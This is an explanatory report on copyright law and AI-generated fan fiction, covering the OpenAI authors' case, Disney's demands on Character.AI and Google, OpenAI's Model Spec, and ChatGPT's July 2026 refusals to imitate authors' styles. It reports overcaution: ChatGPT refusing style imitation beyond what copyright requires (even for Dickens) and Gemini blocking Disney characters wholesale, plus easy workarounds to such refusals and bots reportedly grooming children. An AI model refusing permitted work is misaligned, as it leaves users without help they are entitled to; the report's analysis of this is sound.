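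OpenAI might also be liable for the user's infringement, for example under vicarious liability, which requires that a company had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. The Authors Guild cites a ruling that the power to block users is evidence of the right and ability to supervise. OpenAI can block a request, and it sells subscriptions, but a court would still have to decide whether infringing stories help to sell them. In this case the authors claim vicarious liability only against Microsoft, for OpenAI's copying of books.

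The other route is contributory liability, which applies to companies that help someone else infringe and may have become harder to prove. *Cox v. Sony* was a Supreme Court case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that the decision had eliminated the theory four news companies were using against it, according to *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims* (Clough, 2026).

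Both routes require the user to have infringed. If a fan's free story is fair use, the fan hasn't infringed, so the copyright owner has to show that OpenAI did the copying itself.

### Why a paid service can't borrow AO3's argument

When a copyright owner sues the vendor directly, the court looks at the vendor's own reasons for copying. AO3 can say that nobody profits from the site, but OpenAI sells subscriptions, and in September 2026 the Authors Guild described the company as preparing to go public at a valuation of over $1 trillion.

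The Guild also cites a 1991 case against Kinko's, a copy shop chain that sold students packets of photocopied readings. The students wanted the packets for their education, a purpose that fair use favours, but the court would not let Kinko's rely on its customers' purpose. A vendor that charges for stories is in a similar position, even if every fan gives the stories away. Offering some stories on a free account may not help much, as the makers of the free *Star Trek* film found.

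Commercial use can still be fair. OpenAI points out that the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Google's copying of computer code for the Android phone system was fair, even though Google made a vast amount of money from it. OpenAI also argues that its purpose was new, because the authors wrote their books for people to enjoy, whereas it used them to extract statistical patterns of language. Since *Warhol*, a court has to consider the particular use at issue. OpenAI's argument may win the dispute over training, but it is much weaker for *A Dance with Shadows*, which a fan would read for the same reason they read Martin.

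Vendors have a better argument if they can show that the fan is the story's author and ChatGPT is a tool, like a word processor. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people used to tape television, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. ChatGPT has many more such uses than a video recorder. OpenAI says its models have over a billion users, and notes that some of the authors suing it have used ChatGPT for research and ideas. It also quotes a ruling in which Judge Vince Chhabria called Meta's model a tool that anyone can use to create further expression. The authors quote the same ruling's warning that such models could badly undermine the market for books.

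The tool argument gets stronger as the user contributes more. The WildChat user who planned the *Persona 4* scene contributed much more than Martin's lawyers did. The Copyright Office's view that a prompt alone doesn't make someone an author also weakens the argument when the prompt is short, although owning a story and being responsible for it are separate questions.

The comparison with video recorders has other problems. Sony had no part in how people used its recorders after it sold them, while OpenAI generates every answer on computers it controls. The 1984 ruling also protects a company only from liability for its customers' copying, so it doesn't answer a claim that the company did the copying itself.

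### A bookshop scene and an outline for an eighth novel

Two requests about Rowling's characters illustrate the order's reasoning. One user asks for a 300-word scene from the bookshop story where Harry and Draco argue about where to shelve a cookbook. Another asks for a 2,000-word outline of an eighth novel. The outline retells Voldemort's defeat, then follows Harry's children as they hunt one of his surviving supporters.

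| What Stein compared | Bookshop scene | Outline for an eighth novel |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Harry and Draco | About twenty, with their relationships |
| Plot | Retells none of the novels' events | Retells the ending and continues from it |
| Setting | An invented shop | Hogwarts and the Ministry of Magic |
| Detail | A few hints of an old feud | Enough to follow without having read the novels |

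The outline looks much riskier than the bookshop scene. It combines protected characters, plot and setting in detail, as *A Dance with Shadows* did, and its new villain would help no more than Lady Elra did. If an observer sets aside the ideas in the bookshop scene, such as old enemies who work together, little remains except Harry and Draco. Rowling could still sue over the two characters alone, but Stein's reasoning would give her less support.

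Fair use could reverse the order of risk, making bookshop scenes riskier than an outline. An outline that stays in one fan's chat window is unlikely to reduce Rowling's sales, but a fan who sells a book of bookshop scenes competes with her licensed spin-offs.

A vendor guided by the order would train its assistant to notice how much of an existing plot it was retelling. A famous name is a poor signal, because both requests contain one. The romances that ChatGPT refused to write in 2023 resemble the bookshop scene far more than the outline. OpenAI says it trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted content and built a filter to catch copied text, but it does not explain in its brief what the models learned about characters from that training.

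## Disney's demands on Character.AI and Google, and its licence to OpenAI

Disney got faster results by sending letters to Character.AI and Google than the novelists suing OpenAI, who have waited more than three years for a ruling on fair use. Disney also agreed to let OpenAI's users make pictures and videos of more than 200 of its characters, but the two companies never completed the deal.

### Chatbots built by fans

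Character.AI is a website and app where people build chatbots and talk to ones that others have built. To make a Draco Malfoy bot, a fan names it and writes the greeting that opens every chat. The company's language model then answers as Draco. Anyone else can play out the scene the fan set up and get a different story. In October 2024 the site had over 20 million monthly users, who spent more than an hour a day there on average.

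Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, measured how many of the site's bots come from fandoms. From July 2024 to January 2025, their software started with the users featured on the front page, moved on to everyone those users followed, and so on. It reached about 1.27 million users and collected up to five random bots from each. The analysis covers the 2,135,118 bots with an English greeting of more than 50 letters.

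The researchers used software to pick out names in the greetings and group those that often appeared together. Three language models then matched the names to fandoms, and one of the researchers checked the results by hand. At least one name from a fandom appeared in 53.8% of the bots. But a first name like "Harry" could belong to anyone, so Lee and Joseph also made a stricter count, which required a name of two or more words or at least two names from the same fandom. By that count, 25.5% of the bots came from a fandom.

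The true share of bots that come from fandoms is probably much higher than 25.5%. Two people read a sample of 150 greetings and found a link to a fandom in half of those with no listed name and 65% of those with a single one-word name. If those rates held for the whole collection, about two-thirds of the bots would come from fandoms, though that estimate relies on only 60 greetings.

Most of the popular bots had nothing to do with Disney, and none of the top ten was a Disney character. Animated series, including anime, accounted for 39% of chats with fandom bots, and video games for 17%. Scaramouche, from the game *Genshin Impact*, had 457 million chats, and Levi, from *Attack on Titan*, had 286 million. Bots of real people, such as K-pop singers and athletes, had 2.2 billion chats in total.

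### Disney's letter to Character.AI

Character.AI had removed famous characters before Disney complained. Futurism reported that most bots named Sirius Black, after Harry Potter's godfather, had disappeared, while "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. Superman and Daenerys Targaryen were also gone, according to TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*, but a bot called Harold Putter remained. The company said it used lists of forbidden names, which would explain why adding a middle name got past them.

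Disney wrote to Character.AI in late September 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Disney accused the company of exploiting characters from Disney's own films, Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel without permission, and of infringing trademarks as well as copyrights. Trademark law protects names and images that customers use to identify who made or approved a product, and copyright's fair use defence doesn't apply to it.

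Disney put most weight on the harm to its brand. It cited a report by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which had found bots engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation" with accounts registered to children. Disney wrote that some of the bots infringing its rights were known to behave this way.

Character.AI told reporters it had removed the characters Disney reported. It does not appear to have published a list, but Creative Bloq's *Disney's stand against Character.AI is a small win for artists over AI* names Moana as one of the characters that had been on the site. RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI removed popular bots after copyright complaints* reports that some users complained their private Marvel and Disney bots had also vanished.

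A spokesperson told Axios that it is always up to rights holders to decide how people interact with their characters. The company conceded more than the law requires, because fair use allows some uses without the rights holder's permission. But it did have a legal reason to act quickly. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site that hosts users' uploads can avoid damages if it promptly removes infringing material that an owner reports.

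It is less clear that a chatbot counts as a user's upload. The spokesperson stressed that users generate all the characters, but most users write very little of them. Only a third of the bots that Lee and Joseph collected had a long description, which can run to 500 characters, and just 4% had a definition, the field for detailed instructions. Character.AI's model has to supply most of Moana's knowledge and way of talking, so a court might well see the company as making the copy.

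Disney later became interested in Character.AI's technology. In September 2026 Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left to become Disney's chief technology officer. Character.AI's announcement, *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), said that he would work on new ways to connect fans with Disney's characters and that some of Character.AI's engineers were expected to join him. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the next month, after lawsuits from families who said its bots had led their children to suicide or self-harm.

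On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Disney had won the auction for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology with a bid of $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app. A judge still has to approve both sales, at a hearing on Monday, 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney has not said what it would do with the licence, but it could presumably use it to run its own character chatbots.

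### Google's block on Disney characters

Disney's lawyers wrote to Google on 10 December 2025, accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale", according to PhoneArena's *Disney signs deal with OpenAI allowing its characters to be used*. The complaint covered both the training of Google's models and the pictures and videos they made for users. Cartoon Brew reported that Disney also said the logo of Gemini, Google's assistant, on some pictures falsely implied Disney's approval. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said that talks with Google had made no real progress and that Disney felt it had no choice.

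Google removed dozens of AI videos of Disney characters from YouTube within days of Disney's letter, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*. But Gemini was still generating images of the characters on 23 December, nearly two weeks after the letter.

By February 2026, Gemini had begun refusing requests for Disney characters. Deadline reported this first, and other outlets ran their own tests. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* found that Gemini turned down every Disney request, including ones that only hinted at a character. NDTV's *Google AI Tools Deny Disney Character Prompts Following Copyright Dispute* describes the same refusal. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, written for the Disney fan site WDW News Today, reports mixed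 results, with Gemini producing three of the oldest characters without difficulty.

| Who tested | Gemini refused to draw | Gemini drew |
|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | Every Disney character requested | Shrek, who belongs to NBCUniversal |
| Haughton | Elsa, Bambi, Moana, Darth Vader, Spider-Man | Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse, Donald Duck |

Expired copyright does not explain the exceptions. The 1928 versions of Mickey and Minnie are in the public domain, but Donald first appeared in 1934 and, like Bambi, is still under copyright. Haughton suggests that Google was especially strict about brands Disney had bought, such as Marvel and *Star Wars*, but Elsa, Bambi and Moana come from Disney's own studio. The wording may have made the difference, since Haughton had asked for Mickey, Minnie and Donald at Disney's theme parks. Alternatively, Google may have been adding names to a blocklist in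 stages. Asking for Elsa at a theme park would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

Gemini's refusal message cited "concerns from third-party content providers" and invited the user to edit the prompt. Google does not seem to have confirmed publicly that Disney's letter led to the block, but the message and the timing suggest that it did. Gemini also still drew Shrek, who is not a Disney character.

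All these tests were of pictures, and Gemini's message was only about generating the image. Apart from its complaint about training, Disney's letter was also about pictures and videos. Nobody appears to have checked whether Gemini also stopped writing stories about Elsa, so there is no evidence that the block affected fan fiction.

Google doesn't appear to have a published rule on which characters Gemini will draw or write about. Around the time of the letter, a spokesperson mentioned two tools for copyright owners. Google-Extended lets a website keep its pages out of the training of Google's AI, and Content ID finds copies of owners' material on YouTube. Neither would stop Gemini from drawing a new picture of Elsa, whose image appears on many other people's websites.

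### The licence to OpenAI

Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI the day after it wrote to Google. That autumn, OpenAI had told studios that they would have to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora, its video generator. The agreement would have replaced the opt-out arrangement with permission to use a specific set of characters.

The licence was to last three years and cover more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, and their costumes, vehicles and settings. According to the announcement, which Bizcommunity's *AI to unlock new possibilities in imaginative storytelling* reproduces, fans would be able to make short videos with Sora and still pictures with ChatGPT, and Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so a fan could generate Han Solo only as a drawing or an animation.

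Thor and Loki were on the list of licensed characters. The free version of ChatGPT had refused to write a romance about them in 2023, but under this licence a fan could have made a cartoon of them together. The companies promised controls against harmful content, which might have blocked a romance between adoptive brothers. The licence didn't cover written stories, so it gave fan fiction writers nothing new.

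Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney would receive warrants (rights to buy more shares) instead of a cash fee for licensing its characters, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). According to the announcement, the companies still had to negotiate final agreements.

They never did. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, which also ended its partnership with Disney. No money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026). ChatGPT could still make pictures, but OpenAI had lost the prospect of a licence to use Disney's characters.

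Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) reports that Disney said it would look to other AI platforms. In August, Disney announced a partnership with TikTok to bring fan-made shorts about its characters to Disney+ (Lang, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, 2026). By early December, there was no sign of a new licence with OpenAI.

### The suit against Midjourney

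In June 2025, Disney and Universal also sued Midjourney, an image generator, for letting users make near-exact copies of characters such as Elsa and Homer Simpson. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney that September, and a federal court in California is handling the cases together. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes a September 2026 order requiring Midjourney to hand over the pictures and videos it used to train its models.

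Midjourney has asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing *Cox v. Sony*, as OpenAI did against the news companies. According to *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026), the judge signalled on 23 November that he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged users to infringe. He does not appear to have ruled on fair use.

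### Why one vendor draws a character and another refuses

In December 2025 a fan could get a picture of Darth Vader from Google, while ChatGPT refused to draw copyrighted characters. By February 2026 Google was refusing because Disney had complained, and OpenAI was planning to offer Darth Vader under a licence from Disney. That plan collapsed in March. Copyright in Darth Vader did not change during this period, and no court had decided whether a fan's AI picture of him was fair use.

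It can make sense for a vendor to comply without deciding who is right. If it ignores a letter and later loses in court, the copyright owner can argue that the infringement was wilful, which raises the possible damages. Blocking the character disappoints some users, but it also saves the vendor from having to judge fair use, which depends on what each user wants the picture for.

A block made this way is often both too broad and too narrow. It stops a seller who wants to print Elsa on T-shirts, but also a fan who wants to mock her, though parody has a strong claim to be fair use. It leaves equally protected characters available if their owners haven't complained. Gemini drew Shrek in the same test in which it refused to draw any Disney characters. The fan writer whose reader fed her chapters to ChatGPT would have struggled to get her own characters blocked, because she had no legal department.

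Disney doesn't own Harry or Draco, so its demands would not have affected the bookshop story. But if Rowling or Warner made similar demands, a vendor could suddenly start refusing to help with it, even if neither the law nor the user's plans for the story had changed.

### Control by owners and freedom for fans

Disney's argument about children is hard to dismiss. A chatbot that poses as Moana makes up its answers, and a child may trust them because they seem to come from Moana. Readers of a fan story, by contrast, know that a fan wrote it. Owners also have reason to keep their characters out of conversations like those behind one lawsuit, over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after weeks of talking to a Daenerys Targaryen bot.

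But removing Disney's characters doesn't protect children from other characters. One of the most popular bots that Lee and Joseph found was an invented school bully called Alice, and a bot playing an invented character can manipulate a child just as well. Character.AI's decision in November 2025 to ban minors from open-ended chat addressed the danger more directly, because it applied regardless of who owned the character. The child-safety argument is also weak when an adult asks an assistant for a story.

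Owners also have a commercial case. Character.AI sold subscriptions, and its bots drew on characters that Disney had spent decades developing. If Disney can license AI pictures of Elsa, unlicensed ones may reduce its income, which would count against fair use under the fourth factor. The agreement with OpenAI showed that such a licence had a buyer, but it is weaker evidence of the licence's value because the companies dropped the agreement before anyone paid.

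Some artists welcomed the removals at Character.AI as a sign that AI companies can be made to respect their work. They may find it harder to get the same response, because few illustrators can threaten the company with a lawsuit it couldn't afford, as Disney could.

In a court filing quoted by AllEars, Midjourney supports the fans' side by arguing that copyright does not give owners "absolute control". Midjourney has an obvious interest in saying so, but fair use exists partly to protect uses that owners dislike. Disney is unlikely to license a story that attacks its treatment of Pocahontas. If vendors block whatever an owner objects to, fans will lose this kind of criticism first.

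A user may also make a picture only as a step towards something else. Randall McCarthy, a copyright lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". This is too sweeping, because an unfinished copy can still infringe. But he has a point about vendors, which have to accept or refuse a request before they can know how the user will change the picture or where it will end up.

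Fans of Character.AI also said the bots had introduced them to shows and games they went on to enjoy. This is plausible, but the fans were angry at losing their bots, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on sales. Even if they are right, an owner may still refuse free publicity. Their claim counts against the idea that every unlicensed bot loses the owner a customer.

The owners' case is stronger for pictures and chatbots than for written fan fiction. A viewer can easily mistake an AI picture of Elsa for one of Disney's own, especially without a caption, whereas a 2,000-word story on AO3 carries a fan's name and usually a note saying who owns the characters. Anthropic's instructions to Claude similarly allow it to write about existing characters but not to draw them. Disney's published complaints to Character.AI and Google concern chatbots, pictures, videos and training, and neither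 company has said that Disney asked it to stop writing stories.

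## OpenAI's written rule and ChatGPT's refusals to imitate authors in July 2026

Fans had to find out by trial and error which Disney characters Gemini would draw. OpenAI, by contrast, has had a written rule on creators' rights in its Model Spec since 2024. The rule doesn't mention imitating named authors, but ChatGPT began refusing to do this in July 2026, and OpenAI didn't announce the change.

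### The rule on creators' rights

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Respect creators and their rights" among the rules. As quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the rule requires the assistant to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while still trying to help the user. OpenAI gave two examples, requests for the lyrics of a song and for the text of a paywalled article.

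OpenAI kept the rule when it rewrote the document in February 2025, and its first example was again a user asking for a song's lyrics. Mowshowitz agreed that supplying them would go too far, but wondered in how much detail the model could describe a song.

All these examples involve existing text. The rule covers intellectual property in general, so OpenAI could apply it to Harry and Draco, but neither its wording nor these examples mention fan fiction or characters. The bookshop story repeats nothing from the novels, so it has little in common with a request for lyrics. OpenAI also endorsed people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which favours the fan.

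Whether a user can override a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec depends on the rule's level of authority. The October 2025 version has five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root rule during a conversation. A user can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Under this ranking, a refusal to write like Stephen King requires a rule or instruction that outranks the user.

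Root rules mostly prohibit things, including breaking the law. That doesn't settle the bookshop request, because it is uncertain whether the story is legal.

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A teenager who wants to act out a duel with Draco may be refused under that rule, for reasons unrelated to copyright. OpenAI's usage policies cover what people do with ChatGPT, whereas the Model Spec covers how the model behaves. OpenAI's terms of use have also long forbidden people to use the service to infringe anyone's rights. Whether the bookshop story breaks that term depends, again, on whether it is fair use.

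### The October 2026 version

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance, which covered how the model words its own answers, not whether it may imitate a novelist.

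The creators' rule probably survived the changes much as it was. Neither Infobae's account of the changes nor OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions the rule or fan fiction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, though the new one puts more emphasis on legal violations when explaining the purpose of root rules.

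### No Latency's audit and the change in July

Asking an AI assistant to imitate an author used to be ordinary. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words.

On 15 July 2026, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots based on 35 responses. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) and Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) describe the audit's results.

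| Chatbot | Living authors | Dead authors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Refused and offered something else | Wrote the imitation |
| Perplexity | Refused and offered something else | Refused, according to Android Authority |
| Claude | Wrote it, with a caveat about originality | No separate result reported |
| Copilot | Wrote it, with a caveat about originality | No separate result reported |
| Gemini | Wrote it without a caveat | No separate result reported |

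Twelve days later, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT was refusing to imitate dead authors as well. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style* quotes much of the article. Asked for a story opening in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT declined to write in his "exact style" and then wrote its own opening with small-town dread. It responded similarly to requests for J. K. Rowling, Amy Tan, Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

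Other journalists soon got similar responses. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a request for an Agatha Christie mystery about a woman whose husband disappears. ChatGPT said it couldn't closely imitate Christie, then offered a story with the qualities she is known for. According to Hajdari's *Copyright win*, ChatGPT refused to imitate John Steinbeck for Fast Company, then wrote a 750-word story about the Depression that the magazine hadn't asked for. In Poland, Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate Andrzej Sapkowski, who wrote the *Witcher* books, and the poet Czesław Miłosz.

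Engadget called the Christie response more of a disclaimer than a hard no, which is fair because the user still gets a mystery. But a user who specifically wanted an imitation of Steinbeck doesn't get one. Hajdari writes that in early tests the substitutes often read flatter than the authors' own work, with short paragraphs and little flow.

Users can also get around the refusal easily. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Quietly Bans Author Mimicry in ChatGPT, but a Simple Loophole Remains* notes that a user can leave out King's name and instead describe a small American town, ordinary people and growing dread. In 2023, plain wording got past the refusal of "Hannigram" in the same way.

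### Whether the line is copyright

The Next Web suggested that OpenAI had extended its restriction on imitation from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. The best evidence for this is ChatGPT's statement to Engadget that "Agatha Christie's works are still under copyright". Her work is in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046, but in the United States her novels published before 1931, including the first one about Hercule Poirot, are in the public domain.

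The other results fit the theory less well.

| Author | US copyright in 2026 | ChatGPT after the change |
|---|---|---|
| King, Rowling, Tan | Protected | Refused |
| Sapkowski, Miłosz | Protected | Refused |
| Christie, Hemingway, Steinbeck | Later books protected, earliest ones free | Refused |
| Dickens | Expired | Refused |
| Shakespeare, Marlowe | Expired | Wrote the imitation |
| A. Samad Said, Ramlee Awang Murshid, Hilal Asyraf | Protected | Wrote the imitation |

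Dickens died in 1870, and his novels are out of copyright everywhere. A rule limited to authors in copyright would have let ChatGPT imitate him, as it imitated Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe for Android Authority. The three Malaysian writers in the last row are alive and own the copyrights in their books, according to SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers*, yet ChatGPT imitated them. It refused to imitate a fourth, Ahadiat Akashah.

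OpenAI may still have written a rule about copyright that the model applies badly. The model has to work out from memory whether an author is in copyright, and it might wrongly include Dickens because he is a famous novelist, while missing copyrighted writers who appear less often in its training data. Or OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse requests to imitate a few dozen well-known modern authors, and the model extended those refusals to similar authors. Either could produce mistakes of this kind, so the table doesn't show which is right. It does show that ChatGPT isn't reliably following a rule about copyright.

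Some of these results may also be due to chance. The reports don't give the number of attempts for each author, and a Slashdot commenter recalled Claude refusing to imitate an author's style right after writing a story in it. If ChatGPT refuses to imitate Dickens one time in five, a journalist who asks only once could get a refusal and mistake it for a rule.

### Why refusing a style is more cautious than the law

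US copyright protects what an author has written, but not the author's style. Anyone may write short, plain sentences about a man fishing, even if they sound like Hemingway. Ars Technica notes that an imitation could still infringe if it is substantially similar to the author's actual work, for example by reusing a plot or whole passages, which most people who ask for a style don't request.

Suppose one user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper in the style of J. K. Rowling, with none of her characters, and another asks for the bookshop story without mentioning style. The lighthouse story would use nothing that copyright protects, unless ChatGPT reproduced some of Rowling's sentences. The bookshop story would rely on fair use because it includes two protected characters. By late July ChatGPT would probably have refused to write the lighthouse story in Rowling's style, although it raises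 the smaller legal risk.

OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. Style can add to a story's similarity to the original when the story already borrows other elements, as it did in the Salinger case and in Judge Stein's comparison of ChatGPT's summary with George R. R. Martin's novel. A bookshop story told in Rowling's voice would be slightly riskier than the same story in plain prose.

Lawyers are also unsure how long the old rule about style will last. The law professor Robert Brauneis told Bloomberg Law that nobody had ever been able to imitate individual writers so well and so cheaply. The Next Web reports that the Authors Guild advises writers not to use AI to mimic other people's styles and warns of claims for unfair competition as well as infringement. Unfair competition law can cover work that misleads buyers about who made it. That is a realistic worry if someone sells imitation King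 novels, but it seems unlikely when a user asks for a birthday poem in the style of Dickens.

OpenAI had already limited the imitation of artists' styles in images. Its image model DALL·E 3 declines to imitate living artists. *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in March 2025, when users were turning their photos into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli's films, OpenAI restricted such requests and cited concerns in the creative community. Extending that caution to prose would be a natural next step, even without a new ruling on style.

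### An unwritten rule

The Next Web found no rule in OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec about imitating authors' prose. OpenAI updated the document in August and October 2026, and neither release note mentions such a rule. OpenAI didn't respond when Ars Technica asked about the refusals.

In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI said it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. If the refusals were a settled policy, the October version would have been an obvious place to state it. The company also said the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. It may regard the refusals as one way of applying the creators' rule, which would explain why it added nothing about them.

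That explanation doesn't help the user much. One purpose of the Model Spec, according to the same essay, is to help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, but someone whose request for an imitation of Dickens fails can't tell which it is. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to being open about the important rules and reasons behind ChatGPT's behaviour, and to saying more when it changes that behaviour significantly. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left the principles containing this commitment unchanged. The commitment puts most weight on changes that affect people's fundamental rights, so OpenAI could reply that imitating novelists isn't significant enough. But the refusals affect what writers can do with a product they pay for, and OpenAI could have announced them in one sentence in the release notes.

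The form of the refusals is easier to explain. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the Model Spec to favour "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it can within a limit instead of just declining. Refusing to imitate Steinbeck and then writing 750 words about the Depression fits that description well.

The timing has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI was two months away from asking Stein to rule on the authors' claims without a trial, and one complaint against it cites how closely ChatGPT can match copyrighted text. It also began rolling out a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, starting with paying subscribers on eligible plans and excluding free users. No Latency must have run its tests before 15 July, so it may have tested an older model than Ars Technica did. If so, the two outlets found a difference between models, and OpenAI may not have added a new instruction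 between their tests.

A researcher could still check part of this by asking GPT-5.5 to imitate Dickens outside ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in October, but developers can use it without ChatGPT's own system prompt. If it refuses there too, its training is more likely to be the cause. If it complies, that would suggest the cause was the system prompt, a filter or the newer model.

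### Whether ChatGPT still writes about named characters

None of these reports describes a request for a story about a copyrighted character, so they don't show whether ChatGPT would have written about Harry and Draco in July. The nearest test is Android Authority's request for an opening to the *Odyssey* in King's style. ChatGPT declined to use his exact style but wrote the passage with some of its general qualities. It apparently didn't object to using Homer's story, but Homer's characters have never been under copyright.

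ChatGPT's refusals to imitate an author's style don't imply a ban on fan fiction. Fans usually ask for characters, a pairing and a plot, and only some also ask for the original author's voice. The July reports suggest that ChatGPT would have been more likely to refuse a request that included the words "in the style of J. K. Rowling" than one that didn't. It might have written a story about Harry and Draco but declined to imitate Rowling's voice.

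Since July, OpenAI has added GPT-6 to ChatGPT, and it plans to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from the product on 23 December. Nobody appears to have published a test of how the current models respond to fan fiction requests.

### What seven responses can prove

If No Latency divided its 35 responses evenly, each chatbot gave seven. A single refusal is enough to show that a chatbot sometimes refuses, but seven responses without one are only weak evidence that it never does.

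Suppose a chatbot refuses a share p of all such requests, and each response is independent of the others. The chance of getting n responses with no refusal is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest refusal rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With seven responses, p is about 0.35, so a chatbot could refuse about a third of requests and still have a small but realistic chance of complying with all seven. This limit falls with more responses.

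| Responses, none of them a refusal | Highest plausible refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The first row bears on whether ChatGPT's behavior changed in July. If only three of its seven responses concerned dead authors and it complied with all three, it could already have been refusing more than half of requests to imitate dead authors. Later tests by several outlets make a real change more likely, because they reported refusals for all five of the dead authors they covered, who were from the last two centuries. However, journalists would have had little reason to report that ChatGPT complied, so the coverage may leave out requests that it fulfilled.

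A small sample can still reveal a large difference. Suppose ChatGPT refused all four requests for living authors and complied with all three for dead ones. If the four refusals were distributed at random among the seven requests, all of them would fall on living authors in only one of 35 possible arrangements, or about 3% of the time. The audit's finding that ChatGPT treated living and dead authors differently could therefore be sound, even if the refusal rates are very uncertain.

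Smaller differences take far more data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant refuses 20% of requests about protected characters but only 10% of requests about others. The usual formula for the number of responses needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The test therefore needs about 200 responses per group, while No Latency may have received seven from each chatbot.

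Sending one prompt 200 times wouldn't be enough, because the result might depend on a single word, as it did with "Hannigram". It is better to write more versions of the request than to repeat a few of them many times. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent responses by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each prompt is sent and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, sending 20 prompts ten times each is equivalent to about 54 independent responses, while sending 100 prompts twice each is equivalent to about 154.

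### A fair test for fan fiction

The test should use the same plot for three pairs of characters: Harry and Draco, two invented men, and a pair in the public domain. Each prompt asks for a 2,000-word story, without sex, about two men in their thirties who were once enemies and now open a bookshop together. For the public-domain pair, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty suit the plot better than Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy because they are both men and were enemies. All six couples that ChatGPT refused in 2023 were male, so if the public-domain pair were a man and a woman, it would be unclear whether copyright or sex explained a different result.

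A fourth pair, from a recent novel that few people have read, would separate copyright from fame.

| Characters | Famous | In copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Harry and Draco | Yes | Yes |
| Holmes and Moriarty | Yes | No |
| Two men from a little-known recent novel | No | Yes |
| Two invented men | No | No |

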